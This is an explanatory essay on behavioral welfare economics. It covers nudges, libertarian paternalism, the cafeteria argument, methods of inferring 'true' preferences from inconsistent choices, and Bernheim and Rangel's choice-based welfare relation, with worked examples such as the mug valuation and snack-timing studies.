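# Behavioral Welfare Economics and the Benevolent Planner: Nudges, True Preferences and Correction by AI

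## The benevolent planner and the idea of a nudge

Behavioral welfare economics tries to work out what makes people better off when their own choices give conflicting answers. Economists began to take the problem seriously around 2000, after psychologists had shown in many experiments that people choose differently depending on how the options are presented. Supporters of libertarian paternalism, a policy program from the same years, hold that employers, governments and other institutions should steer people toward what is good for them while leaving them free to choose otherwise. The program depends on behavioral welfare economics because anyone who steers people for their own good needs an account of what is good for them. People who build AI systems to advise others need the same account.

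### Reading welfare from choices

The economist Robert Sugden (2023), in *Does behavioural public policy correct individuals' 'biases' and 'errors'?*, describes a consensus among economists from the 1940s to the 1990s that a policy is good for a person to the extent that it satisfies her preferences, and that her choices show what those preferences are. This consensus supplied the basis for market regulation and cost-benefit analysis. Part of its appeal was its modesty, since a planner was to judge an intervention by the preferences of the people it affected, whatever the planner might think good for them. Woodford (2017), in *Individualistic Welfare Analysis in the Age of Behavioral Science*, traces this practice back at least to Vilfredo Pareto.

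In 2016, the Stanford economist Douglas Bernheim broke the approach into three premises: each person is the best judge of her own well-being; her judgments rest on stable and coherent preferences; and she chooses according to those preferences, aiming to benefit herself. Suppose a policy leads a woman named Norma to eat a salad instead of a sandwich. Philosophers could debate whether she is better off, but the three premises let an economist ask a factual question instead, whether Norma would choose the salad over the sandwich. Economists call the ranking of options implied by a person's actual choices her revealed preference.

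The swap works only if the question of fact has one answer. If Norma takes the salad when the menu lists salads first and the sandwich when it lists sandwiches first, her choices rank each meal above the other, and an economist can't infer her welfare from them. So her preferences have to be stable over time. They also have to be context-independent, meaning the same whatever the order of the menu, the wording of the question or the hour of the day.

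Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, give a fuller list of what economists assume: that people always choose what is best for them, that trivial features of presentation make no difference, and that people can compare any two options and never rank options in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. These assumptions often let an economist estimate how a tax affects people's welfare from a few measurable numbers, such as how far purchases fall when the price goes up. Bernheim and Taubinsky grant that the assumptions may look stringent to a psychologist.

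The experiments make the list hard to believe. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes one in which researchers asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked at what prices they would sell it back. Every student could leave with either the mug or money, so both groups faced the same decision. Yet the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. In another experiment, office workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who picked in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack such as a Mars bar, whatever the hour of delivery.

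The psychology is fairly clear in both cases. People give more weight to losing a mug than to gaining one, and hungry people pay more attention to filling food. However, this doesn't establish which choice is correct. It would be hard to defend doubling the value of a mug because of how someone phrased the question, but we still don't know whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who gave libertarian paternalism its name, collected cases with more at stake. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) point out that patients agree to a risky procedure far more readily when told that 90 percent of those who have it are alive after five years than when told that 10 percent are dead. The wording sways doctors too. In a draft of the same article, Sunstein and Thaler describe researchers who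 asked people for the least and the most they would pay to cut a small yearly risk of dying on the road. For one such reduction, people's maximum was £149 when the researchers opened with £25, but their minimum was £232 when the researchers opened with £75.

Bernheim and Taubinsky sort the resulting doubts into two critiques. The consistency critique is that choices shift with irrelevant features of the situation, so either people have no stable preferences or their choices reflect those preferences only loosely. The fallibility critique is that people often judge badly what will be good for them. Economists who take fallibility seriously use the term "internality" for a harm that a person's choice does to their future self, such as the lung disease that a smoker risks at sixty by smoking at twenty. An externality, such as smoke from a factory, harms somebody else. Policy makers who tax cigarettes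 for the smoker's own sake assume that the young smoker gives the future harm too little weight. But the smoker's choices can't show how much weight would be right, because those choices are what is in doubt.

### The planner and her tools

Welfare economists commonly address their advice to a benevolent planner, an imagined decision-maker who wants only to make people better off. Sugden (2013), in *The behavioural economist and the social planner*, treats whom to advise as an open question that affects how economists should respond to the behavioral findings, though most of the field has continued to address the planner.

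Sunstein and Thaler use the word "planner" for anyone who designs rules, procedures or information for other people to use. In most of their examples the planner works for a firm rather than a government, such as a human resources manager who decides which health insurance plans to offer. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, they instead call the planner a choice architect, meaning whoever designs the setting in which others choose. Sunstein (2013), in *Behavioral Economics and Paternalism*, gives grocery stores, hospitals, mortgages, websites and applications for a driver's license as examples of such settings.

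One of the choice architect's main tools is the default, which is what happens if a person makes no choice. Changing a default is one kind of nudge, which is a change in the setting in which people choose that steers them without removing options or changing prices much. A ban on cigarettes removes an option and a heavy tax raises the price a lot, so neither is a nudge, but a printed warning is. Sunstein's undated online post *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* calls warnings, labels and reminders educative nudges, and automatic enrollment and store layout architectural ones.

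The line between a nudge and a mandate is blurry. Putting fruit ahead of dessert in a cafeteria is mild, while moving the desserts to another place, so that diners have to get up again after the meal, makes getting dessert more of a chore. Sunstein and Thaler concede that the burden of rejecting the planner's preferred option runs along a continuum. Even under a seat belt law, a determined driver can go unbelted and pay the fine, and as the expected fine shrinks toward zero, the law comes to resemble a nudge.

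Sunstein and Thaler call a policy paternalistic if it attempts to influence people's choices in a way that will make those same people better off. Because this definition depends on the policy's aim, a nudge need not be paternalistic. For example, a British government team has designed letters and other prompts that get people to pay their taxes on time. These help the treasury but don't particularly benefit the taxpayer.

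### The cafeteria

Sunstein and Thaler make their case with the example of a cafeteria. The director notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line, and something has to come first. Sunstein and Thaler describe four strategies she could follow. She could arrange the food to make the customers best off, all things considered; arrange it at random; try to make the customers as obese as possible; or give them what she thinks they would choose on their own.

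Nobody wants the director to arrange the food to make customers obese, and Sunstein and Thaler doubt that anyone would defend arranging it at random. An opponent of paternalism will probably say that she should give customers what they would choose on their own, but Sunstein and Thaler have an ingenious reply. If customers take cake when the cake comes first and fruit when the fruit comes first, they would choose nothing on their own, because every cafeteria line has an order. Their true preferences, as Sunstein and Thaler put it, "do not formally exist." That leaves the director to arrange the food for the customers' welfare, which is paternalism.

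They claim that the way options are arranged strongly influences what people choose, but only within the range where people have no settled view. Outside that range, a cafeteria with competitors will lose its customers if it serves healthy but terrible food, and no default will get most workers to save 99 percent of their pay.

The same reasoning applies to a retirement plan. An employer has to decide what happens to workers who never return the form, and leaving them out of the plan is only one possible default. At one company, switching from enrolling people on request to enrolling them unless they objected raised initial enrollment from 49 to 86 percent. Legislators also have to set defaults, such as whether an employer needs a reason to dismiss a worker whose contract doesn't cover dismissal.

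### Is paternalism unavoidable?

Sunstein and Thaler conclude from examples like these that a form of paternalism can't be avoided and that the anti-paternalist position is "a literal nonstarter." They reason that some arrangement has to exist and that any arrangement will affect what people choose, so the designer can't avoid influencing people and therefore can't avoid being a paternalist.

The final step doesn't follow, though everything before it is right wherever placement matters. On Sunstein and Thaler's own definition, paternalism depends on what the designer is trying to do. A director might put out dishes in the order they leave the kitchen, arrange them to keep the line moving quickly, or give the best spot to whatever earns the most. Each choice influences her customers just as surely as putting the fruit first, but none is paternalistic, because she isn't trying to make them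 better off. Random placement and the obesity plan aren't paternalistic either, so the list of four already contains two ways of avoiding paternalism.

The slip is easiest to see in a five-page companion essay for economists, *Libertarian Paternalism*. Thaler and Sunstein (2003) first call a policy paternalistic if someone selects it with the goal of making people better off. Two pages later, they describe paternalism "in the form of effects on individual choices" as often unavoidable, which shifts the definition from aim to effect. An opponent of paternalism can consistently grant all of these effects and object only to the aim. Econlib's *Escaping Paternalism Book Club, Part 5*, a commentary on an antipaternalist book, relays a similar complaint that a vague enough definition makes everybody a paternalist. Sunstein counts GPS navigation as a mild form of paternalism, and the book responds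 by asking whether consulting a map is paternalism too.

Sunstein and Thaler make a similar move against people who would rather have no default. An employer could insist that every worker tick either yes or no. They answer that this too is paternalistic, since many workers would prefer not to have to choose. But an employer who demands an answer because she wants to know what her staff want isn't trying to improve anybody. (They are right that the rule has effects of its own. It produces more enrollment than a sign-up form does, and less than automatic enrollment.)

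The director may still have good reason to care about her customers' welfare, and the same articles offer a better argument for this. It would be strange to refuse the order that does people good if she has to pick one, knows roughly what each will do, and has no strong reason to favor another. That argument seems right, but it depends on conditions, while the unavoidability claim seemed to need none. The director must have no competing duty, for instance to her shareholders. Sunstein and Thaler say that profit is the wrong goal for a cafeteria with a captive clientele, as in a school or a dormitory, and that she often has some discretion even under competition. She must also be trustworthy. They admit that error and overreach are real dangers when the planner is a government, and they rely on the freedom to opt out as the safeguard. Most importantly, she must know which arrangement is good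 for people.

Inevitability also doesn't support optional steps, such as moving the desserts to another place or offering Save More Tomorrow. Under that plan, which Thaler designed with Shlomo Benartzi, workers agree in advance to save more each time they get a raise. Thaler and Sunstein discuss both under a heading that describes them as going beyond the inevitable, and they defend the dessert arrangement by arguing that some diners would be glad of help in resisting temptation. Most of the moral case for libertarian paternalism rests on claims like this one about what people themselves want.

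### "As judged by themselves"

In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein say they aim to make choosers better off, "*as judged by themselves*" (italics in the original). Sunstein still uses the phrase, which he abbreviates to AJBT.

The formula makes the planner look more like an assistant than someone gently getting people to live as she thinks they should. Sunstein's favorite comparison is GPS, where the driver chooses the destination, the device suggests a route, and a driver who prefers the coast road can ignore it. Infante and colleagues compare the planner with a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The child isn't making a mistake, since it wants the chocolate and will enjoy it, but the parent overrules it for the sake of something it can't yet understand. Most adults would resent being treated this way. The planner avoids treating a customer like the child if she can say that he went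 wrong *by his own standards* when he took the cake.

The formula does have content. Sunstein and Thaler describe a study in which employees looked at the range of retirement incomes to expect from three unlabeled investment portfolios. One was the employee's own, and the other two matched the average and the median choices of their colleagues. Only 20 percent preferred their own portfolio to the median one. The employees did judge for themselves, and their judgment went against their own earlier choices. A skeptic could still say that the income projections were just another way of presenting the options, and ask why a judgment based on them should outrank the one made on the enrollment form. One answer is that the projections gave people relevant information that the form didn't, but this depends on a view about which information ought to count.

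The cafeteria case is harder because customers whose preferences do not formally exist are supposed to judge how well the director has served them. It is also unclear when they should judge. A man may be pleased with his cake at lunch and regret it by evening, and he might have been content with the fruit. Infante and colleagues observe that Thaler and Sunstein come closest to an answer when they describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The judge is then a hypothetical, improved version of the customer, who cannot be consulted.

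Thaler and Sunstein use a different standard in their essay for economists, where they want "better off" to be measured as objectively as possible. A doctor could apply that standard without asking the customer anything. Sugden thinks this often happens in practice, and that economists shouldn't say "as judged by themselves" when they mean "as judged by us." He objects more to the lack of candor than to the paternalism. He accepts that an elected government may be paternalistic if voters have given it a mandate and it is honest about its reasons.

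### Three camps

People who accept the behavioral findings still disagree about what to do with them. In *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2026) sorts these people into three camps. Coercive paternalists think the findings undermine John Stuart Mill's harm principle, the rule that society may use power over a person against his will only to prevent harm to others. They favor mandates and bans. Libertarian paternalists favor nudges. Antipaternalists think the findings justify at most what they call boosts, efforts to improve people's general ability to choose, such as lessons in statistics or personal finance.

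In the online post, Sunstein imagines a debate among the camps. Coercive paternalists such as the philosopher Sarah Conly ask why anyone who has documented so many ruinous mistakes would leave people free to go on making them. Antipaternalists such as Mario Rizzo and Riccardo Rebonato doubt that these choices are mistakes, since people who eat a lot of brownies may just like brownies. They add that officials often know too little or answer to private interests, and that people learn from their errors. Libertarian paternalists tell the antipaternalists that every website has a design and so nudges somebody, and they ask the coercive paternalists what gives them the right to take a choice away. Sunstein regards these positions as tendencies more than fixed doctrines. He is a libertarian paternalist himself but supports compulsory seat belts.

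Sunstein proposes settling the dispute by asking which approach does most for welfare in a given setting. When people differ, nudges often work better than mandates, because people can ignore a nudge that doesn't suit them. The case for coercion is stronger when all or most people are making the same mistake. When people differ, have the information they need and are unbiased, it makes sense to leave them alone.

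This division is sensible, but antipaternalists have a reason to object to it. Each of the conditions depends partly on who is making mistakes, and some antipaternalists deny that outsiders can reliably tell a mistake from a taste. They won't agree that anyone can check which condition holds.

### The planner's four tasks

A planner who wants to steer people for their own good, gently or by force, therefore has four tasks. The first is to identify a mistake. Sometimes that is easy. When energy suppliers sell an identical product at different prices, a household that picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake by almost anyone's standards. It is much harder to say that the man with the cake has made one. The second task is to work out what preference he would have acted on if he hadn't made a mistake. Economists have tried to do this in several ways.

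She also has to steer his choice, ideally with an arrangement that doesn't get in the way of the woman behind him in line, who already knows what she wants. And she has to judge the result. Thaler and Sunstein suggest counting how many people opt out, on the theory that those who stay put are satisfied enough. But their own evidence on defaults makes that a weak test. In the retirement plan that Sunstein and Thaler discuss, the default was to save 3 percent of pay. Fewer than 1 percent of the workers hired before automatic enrollment had picked that rate, but most of those hired under the default kept it.

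## Working out what people would choose without mistakes

If the man with the cake made a mistake, the planner still has to work out what he would have chosen otherwise. Economists who attempt this use a procedure that Infante and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, call preference purification. The economist starts with a record of choices or survey answers, some of which conflict, decides which influences on them count as faulty reasoning, and works out what the person would have chosen without those influences. The result is a consistent ranking of the options, and the planner counts a policy as good for the person if it gets him something higher in the ranking. Many economists treat this ranking as his latent preferences, the ones he supposedly had all along, though critics doubt that such preferences exist.

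Thaler and Sunstein use an informal version of this procedure when they consider what a customer would choose with full attention, information, cognitive ability and self-control. The attention condition is much easier to apply than the self-control condition. If a customer may have missed the fruit, the planner can point to it and see whether he changes his mind. But a man on a diet who eats cake has lost control of himself only if losing weight matters more to him than the cake, which is what the planner needs the test to find out.

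### Mistakes an outsider can check

Energy tariffs are the easy case because the product is identical, but households often miss the cheapest tariff when the pricing is complicated. If one supplier charges £100 a year plus 25p a unit, and another charges 30p a unit with no fixed fee, a household that uses 3,000 units a year pays £850 under the first tariff and £900 under the second. If it picks the second because it dislikes fixed fees, it pays £50 more for the same energy. The planner needs to know how much energy the household uses, since the second tariff is cheaper below 2,000 units. She needs to know little about what the household wants, beyond the fact that people would rather pay less for the same thing.

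Infante and colleagues explain that this case is so easy because the tariffs can be ranked by price, and that ranking doesn't depend on the customer's psychology. There is no similar way to rank an apple against a Mars bar.

Outsiders can also check some beliefs. The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, describes a vegetarian who wants a sweet snack without meat. She turns down a mince pie because she doesn't know that it is sweet and meat-free, and settles for a worse snack. Thoma distinguishes a person's ends, the things she wants for their own sake, from her beliefs about how to get them. The vegetarian is wrong only about how to get what she wants, so a planner can correct her without overruling her ends.

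Bernheim has proposed a two-part test for mistakes of this kind. Under it, a choice counts as a mistake if the person's understanding of the options conflicts with information available to her, and if she would have chosen differently had she understood them correctly. The second condition excludes choices that need no correction because the person would have made them even with a correct understanding.

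Infante and colleagues describe a method that the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin use to detect false beliefs from choices alone. Suppose a gambler has just watched a fair coin land heads five times in a row. Someone offers him either $110 if the next toss is heads or $100 if it is tails, and he chooses the bet on tails. If he prefers more money to less, he must think tails is more likely than heads. The coin's long-run record shows that it isn't, and Kőszegi and Rabin call this a revealed mistake in beliefs. The economist then replaces the gambler's belief with the correct odds and concludes that he would have bet on heads.

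This inference also holds only if a dollar is worth as much to him after heads as after tails. That is reasonable for a coin toss, but a farmer who prefers $100 in a drought to $110 in a wet year may have the odds right and expect to need the money more in a drought. The method also works only where a belief can be compared with a frequency, so statistics could not show that a man who understands what cake is should have preferred fruit.

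### Separating the preference from the frame

Customers who take whatever comes first in the line usually have no false belief to correct. To analyze their choices, an economist needs to account for how the arrangement affects them. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, supply a notation in which A is the set of options and f is the frame, an observable feature of the situation that affects the choice although it is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. They record what a person picks from each pair (A, f), rather than from A alone as in standard theory, so one menu can go with several different choices.

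In one of their examples, a person values each option at some amount and adds a bonus to whichever option is the default. Say a worker values one pension plan at 10 and another at 12, and the bonus is 3. She keeps the first plan when it is the default, because 13 is more than 12, and she keeps the second plan when that is the default. An observer can't tell from these two choices which plan she likes better. But if neither plan is the default, neither gets the bonus, and she picks the second. A planner who trusts this model should therefore make the second plan the default.

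The conclusion depends on reading the bonus as a psychological quirk. If the bonus instead stands for the real nuisance of changing plans, a worker who stays with the first plan hasn't made a mistake, yet the observer would see the same choices.

Another of Salant and Rubinstein's models separates what people notice from what they like. A diner might notice soup first, then salad, then pie, but like pie best and soup least. She takes the soup if she has time to consider only one dish, the salad if she has time for two, and the pie if she has time for all three. An economist who knows how many dishes she considered can work out both orders by offering her two dishes at a time. Her choice shows which dish she notices first when she considers only one of them, and which she prefers when she considers both. An economist who doesn't know how many she considered can say that she prefers one dish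 to another only if she notices it first and likes it more. No pair of these dishes meets that condition, so he learns nothing about her tastes.

The details also matter to a planner who controls the order of a list. Some people take the first option that is good enough. Their choices make all the satisfactory options look equally good, since each is chosen whenever it comes first. Salant and Rubinstein point out that a planner would still want the better options nearer the top. However, they have reservations about inferring well-being from choices at all, and they consider well-being and choice independent in principle.

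### Correcting a patient's answers

Doctors have to work out what a patient would choose without mistakes when they choose for someone who is unconscious. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) worked out a correction that applies when the doctor has the patient's earlier answers to a survey about hypothetical gambles with the patient's health, but those answers are inconsistent with each other.

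Together, they violate expected utility theory, which many economists regard as the correct theory of how to choose under risk. The theory assigns each outcome a number, called its utility. The value of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability, and a rational person picks the option with the highest value.

People often violate the theory. In a puzzle named after the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 percent chance of $500,000. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that 0.11 × U($500,000) is greater than 0.10 × U($2.5 million). The second implies the reverse. No set of utilities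 can fit both preferences, and, as Infante and colleagues note, the theory doesn't determine which one should change.

Bleichrodt and colleagues would prefer to have an interviewer go back over the conflicting answers with the patient, and they offer their correction for cases where nobody can. It relies on prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose. In prospect theory, people respond to a probability p as if it were a different number, the weight w(p). They also think of outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they give losses extra weight. Bleichrodt and colleagues treat both departures from expected utility as biases. They use prospect theory to estimate the patient's utilities, then use those utilities to calculate expected utility with the true probabilities and no extra weight on losses.

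An invented patient shows what this does. He has said that he is indifferent between living 7 more years for certain and a treatment with a 50 percent chance of 20 years, where failure means immediate death. Set U(20) = 1 and U(0) = 0, which only fixes the scale. If he follows expected utility theory, the certain years must be worth exactly as much to him as the gamble:

U(7) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50

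Now suppose he follows prospect theory instead, with immediate death as the reference point so that every extra year counts as a gain, and that he gives a 50 percent chance a weight of only 0.42. The same answer then yields a lower utility for the 7 years:

U(7) = w(0.5) × 1 = 0.42

Next the doctor must choose between 7 certain years and a treatment with a 45 percent chance of 20 years. The patient would take the certain years, because he thought them just as good as a 50 percent chance of 20 years, and a 45 percent chance is worse. But a doctor who uses the corrected model values the certain years at 0.42 and the treatment at 0.45, so she picks the treatment.

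| Model | 7 certain years | 45% chance of 20 years | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, fitted to his answer | 0.50 | 0.45 | Certain years |
| Prospect theory | 0.42 | Less than 0.42 | Certain years |
| Corrected model | 0.42 | 0.45 | Treatment |

For any chance of success between 42 and 50 percent, the doctor likewise gambles with the patient's life although the patient's own answer implies that he would refuse.

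This could still be the right thing to do. If the patient treats an even chance as though it were less than even, he resembles the gambler who thought tails was due, and he might thank the doctor for getting the odds right. Some evidence also suggests that prospect theory yields the right utilities. *Merely Means Paternalist?* (Thoma 2023) mentions two studies in which these utilities matched the ones people gave when they compared outcomes without risk, though one study covered only simple gambles for money in which nobody could lose anything.

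Thoma rejects the correction, even after granting that expected utility theory is the right standard and that prospect theory describes people accurately. Her argument uses the Cookie Monster, who values every cookie equally however many he has eaten. He can choose between 47 cookies for certain and a gamble with an even chance of 100 cookies or none. The gamble is worth 50 cookies on average, but he prefers not to take chances, so he takes the 47 and would accept as few as 45. His cousin values cookies just as he does but doesn't mind taking chances, so she takes the gamble. Thoma thinks neither of them is irrational.

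Both cousins can satisfy expected utility theory, which allows people to be cautious as long as they are consistent about it. But if the utilities in the corrected model measure how much the patient values each outcome, then multiplying them by the true probabilities treats him as neutral about risk, like the Cookie Monster's cousin. Bleichrodt and colleagues in effect assume that everyone is trying to be neutral and failing. The patient may instead understand what a 50 percent chance is and want better odds before he risks his life.

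Loss aversion raises a similar difficulty. Bleichrodt and colleagues accept that people can have real reasons to give a loss more weight than an equal gain, and they want to correct only the part of loss aversion that comes from how the options are described. But it is hard to tell the two parts apart from choices alone. Thoma imagines two people who make identical choices among gambles. One cares only about money, while the other also cares, for its own sake, about the chance of avoiding any loss. The correction may help the first person, but it removes something the second values.

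Thoma instead looks for the version of expected utility theory that stays closest to the person's actual choices. Our patient has given only one answer, so a version with U(7) = 0.50 fits perfectly, and he keeps his certain years. I think this rule is better for a doctor who can't ask, because the patient bears the risk and the doctor has no independent evidence that he misjudged it.

 

However, when a patient's answers conflict, the rule's closest fit is only a compromise among them, and any real misjudgments in those answers influence it.

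### People whose choices don't change

Another approach is to find people whose choices the frame doesn't affect and use those choices as a guide. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to do this even when the data include only one choice per person. In their example, an internet company wants to use its customers' data to target advertising. Suppose 40 percent of customers give permission when they have to opt in, and 65 percent do when they have to opt out to refuse.

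The 40 percent who opt in under one policy and the 35 percent who opt out under the other are all going against the default. Goldin and Reck assume that the two groups of customers are alike, as they would be if the company assigned the policies at random, and that no one rejects an option because it is the default. If so, 40 percent of customers would say yes under either policy and 35 percent would say no under either. That means 75 percent choose consistently, and 40/75 of them, or about 53 percent, are in favor.

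To treat these choices as preferences, Goldin and Reck also assume that people who choose consistently choose what they prefer, and that the frame doesn't change what people want. Buying hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer isn't inconsistent, because the season is a good reason to want something different.

If some customers are contrarians who always reject the default, the method wrongly counts them as consistent. It counts half of them as in favor and half as against, which pulls the estimate toward 50 percent. The true share in favor among consistent customers is then at least 53 percent.

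The remaining 25 percent follow the default, whatever it is, and they are the people a choice architect most wants to know about. Without further assumptions, Goldin and Reck can conclude only that between 40 and 65 percent of all customers prefer to give permission. If there may be contrarians, the range widens to between 5 and 100 percent.

An economist can narrow the range by assuming that the other customers want the same things as the consistent ones, but that assumption will often be false. Suppose some customers strongly object to the use of their data, while the rest barely care. The objectors will take the trouble to opt out, and many of the others will stay with the default. Objectors will then make up a larger share of the consistent group than of all customers.

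Goldin and Reck suggest two remedies. One is to compare people who are alike in other ways. If educated customers are both more protective of their data and less swayed by defaults, the economist can estimate preferences separately at each level of education. The other is to change how carefully people choose without changing what they want, for example by having some of them memorize a ten-digit number first. When people's consistency depends on how much attention they have available, this helps to show what they prefer.

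They applied their methods to workplace pension enrollment data. A sizable majority of the consistent employees preferred to enroll, and under plausible assumptions, a majority of all employees did too. But employees who were likely to leave the firm within two years disproportionately preferred to stay out. Automatic enrollment may therefore suit most employees but enroll some who would prefer not to be in the plan.

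The method can't detect a mistake that people make under every frame. In Goldin and Reck's example, people choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. Some take the smaller sum whichever option is the default, because they give too much weight to the present. Their choices are consistent, so an economist who varied only the default would conclude that they prefer the smaller sum.

Other economists use as the reference group experts, whom they identify by occupation, experience or knowledge of the subject. For example, the headache remedies pharmacists buy for themselves might show what other shoppers would buy if they knew as much. Selecting the group by expertise deals with ignorance better than selecting it by consistency, but pharmacists may also have different tastes or more money than other shoppers.

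Sunstein has combined several of these ideas in what he calls Hayekian behavioral economics, after Friedrich Hayek, the economist who stressed how little planners can know. A Hayekian planner sets her own preferences aside and asks what people choose when conditions are good. She looks at consistent choosers, informed choosers and people who choose actively instead of accepting a default. She also looks for choices that people make when they consider the whole problem and aren't too optimistic or too focused on the present. Sunstein finds the approach appealing but doesn't fully accept it. He thinks that even choices made in good conditions can be bad for people, and that when they are, people's welfare should come first.

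### What is the mug worth?

None of this settles the value of the coffee mug, which sellers put at $7.12 and choosers at $3.12. The students knew what a mug was, so they had no false belief to correct, and a price list can't rank mugs against money as it can rank energy tariffs. An economist who regards loss aversion as a bias will distrust the sellers' figure and settle near $3.12. Another might explain the same data by saying that people don't appreciate a mug until they have one, and settle near $7.12.

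Goldin and Reck's method doesn't help much either. A price of $5 is above the choosers' median, so at most half of them would take the mug over $5, and below the sellers' median, so at least half of them would keep it. The range for the share of students who truly prefer the mug to $5 therefore includes 50 percent, and we can't tell from these medians whether the true share is more or less than half. Cost-benefit analysts have the same trouble when residents would demand a large sum to give up a park but would pay only a small one to keep it.

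The economist has to judge which frame deserves more trust. Sugden wants public decision-makers to make such judgments openly, under an approach he calls regularisation, instead of presenting them as discoveries about people's true preferences. In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) find no consensus on how to make this inference, and they likewise ask theorists to be explicit about the values they rely on. A planner who would rather not judge can leave the mug's value open between the two figures. Bernheim and the economist Antonio Rangel do roughly this, ranking one option above another only where a person's choices agree.

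## Ranking options only where a person's choices agree

Most economists who purify preferences assume that a person's choices reflect something else, such as her true objectives, and try to identify it. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) define welfare by the choices themselves. If a woman would always take an apple over a slice of cake, a planner has enough reason to give her the apple, whether or not the choice reflects a stable taste for apples. Where her choices conflict, the planner leaves the options unranked.

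Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, gives a reason for not looking for the preferences behind a person's choices. A man can keep a whole prize or share it equally with a partner, and he always shares because keeping it would make him feel guilty. He might be happier if someone else forced the whole prize on him, since he would have nothing to feel guilty about. But his choices can't show this, because if he could ask someone to impose the unequal split, he would be responsible for asking and might well refuse. A planner who follows his choices will share the prize and may leave him less happy than he could be. Bernheim thinks choices can still be the right guide, perhaps because they are good proxies for well-being or because governments behave better when they defer to people's choices.

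### When are two options the same?

A planner can't say that two choices conflict until she has decided what the person was choosing between. Bernheim and Rangel describe each decision as a generalized choice situation, written (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is an ancillary condition, such as the time of the choice, the default, or a number someone mentions just before asking the person for a price. Salant and Rubinstein, who independently developed similar notation, call this condition a frame.

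In principle, any of these could be treated as part of the option instead. If an apple ordered after lunch and an apple ordered at five o'clock are different goods, someone who orders an apple at one time and a chocolate bar at the other isn't being inconsistent. But then his orders can't guide a planner who orders for him, because she can't give him an apple that he ordered himself.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore suggest asking whether a condition stays the same when the planner takes over the decision. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its color belongs to the option. The chooser's mood while choosing doesn't carry over to the planner's decision, so it belongs to the ancillary condition. Hunger can belong to either, depending on when it occurs. A man's hunger when he eats affects how much good the food does him, so it belongs to the option, but his hunger when he fills in the order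 form belongs to the ancillary condition.

The planner also has to decide which situations count as evidence. Bernheim and Rangel call these the welfare-relevant domain, and they use it to define a relation called P*:

x P* y if, in every welfare-relevant situation where x and y are both available, the person does not choose y.

x beats y if a person never chooses y when she could have x. She doesn't have to choose x every time, because she may like some third option better. If she sometimes chooses x when y is available and sometimes chooses y when x is available, neither beats the other.

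### An apple, a chocolate bar and a slice of cake

The experiment on employees' snack choices shows the kind of conflict that P* has to handle. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. The employees chose among fruit, chocolate bars, crisps and nuts for delivery a week later. Half chose right after lunch and half in the late afternoon. Within each half, the researchers promised some employees delivery after lunch and others delivery in the late afternoon, which made four groups of 50. The table gives the share of each group that ordered fruit.

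| Delivery time | Ordered after lunch | Ordered in the late afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| After lunch | 74% | 56% |
| Late afternoon | 44% | 22% |

The difference between the rows is easy to defend, since people may reasonably want more filling food for a time when they will be hungry. The difference between the columns is harder to defend, because the snack and the time of eating are the same, but about 20 percentage points fewer people ordered fruit if they were hungry when they ordered.

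These were different groups, so the researchers didn't observe anyone ordering at both times. But suppose a single worker behaves as the groups did, and the menu also includes cake. Her snack always arrives at half past four.

| Snacks on offer | She orders after lunch | She orders in the late afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, bar | Apple | Bar |
| Apple, cake | Apple | Apple |
| Bar, cake | Bar | Bar |
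| Apple, bar, cake | Apple | Bar |

She never orders cake when she could have an apple or a bar, so both beat cake. A planner who replaces her cake with either one makes her better off by this standard. But neither the apple nor the bar beats the other, because she sometimes orders each when the other is available.

If the planner discards the afternoon orders, the apple ranks first, the bar second and cake third. If she discards the after-lunch orders instead, the bar ranks first. The worker's orders are the same in both cases, so the ranking depends on which ones the planner discards.

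### What P* guarantees

A planner couldn't use a ranking in which tea beat coffee, coffee beat juice and juice beat tea, because whatever she served, something else would be better. P* rules out such circles under two mild assumptions. The welfare-relevant situations must include at least one for every finite menu, and the person must always choose something. (Walking away can be an option on the menu.)

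To see why, suppose there were a circle and the person were offered all three drinks. She can't choose coffee while tea is available, because tea beats it. For the same reason, she can't choose juice while coffee is available, or tea while juice is. That leaves her nothing to choose, which contradicts the second assumption. The argument works for a circle of any length.

One option can beat a second, and the second can beat a third, without the first beating the third. Suppose that, from two drinks at a time, a person takes tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, and that she takes tea when all three are available. Tea beats coffee and coffee beats juice, but neither tea nor juice beats the other, because she takes juice when those are the only two and tea from the full menu. A planner who knew only her choices between pairs would find a cycle, and would need to learn or predict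 what she would take from the full menu.

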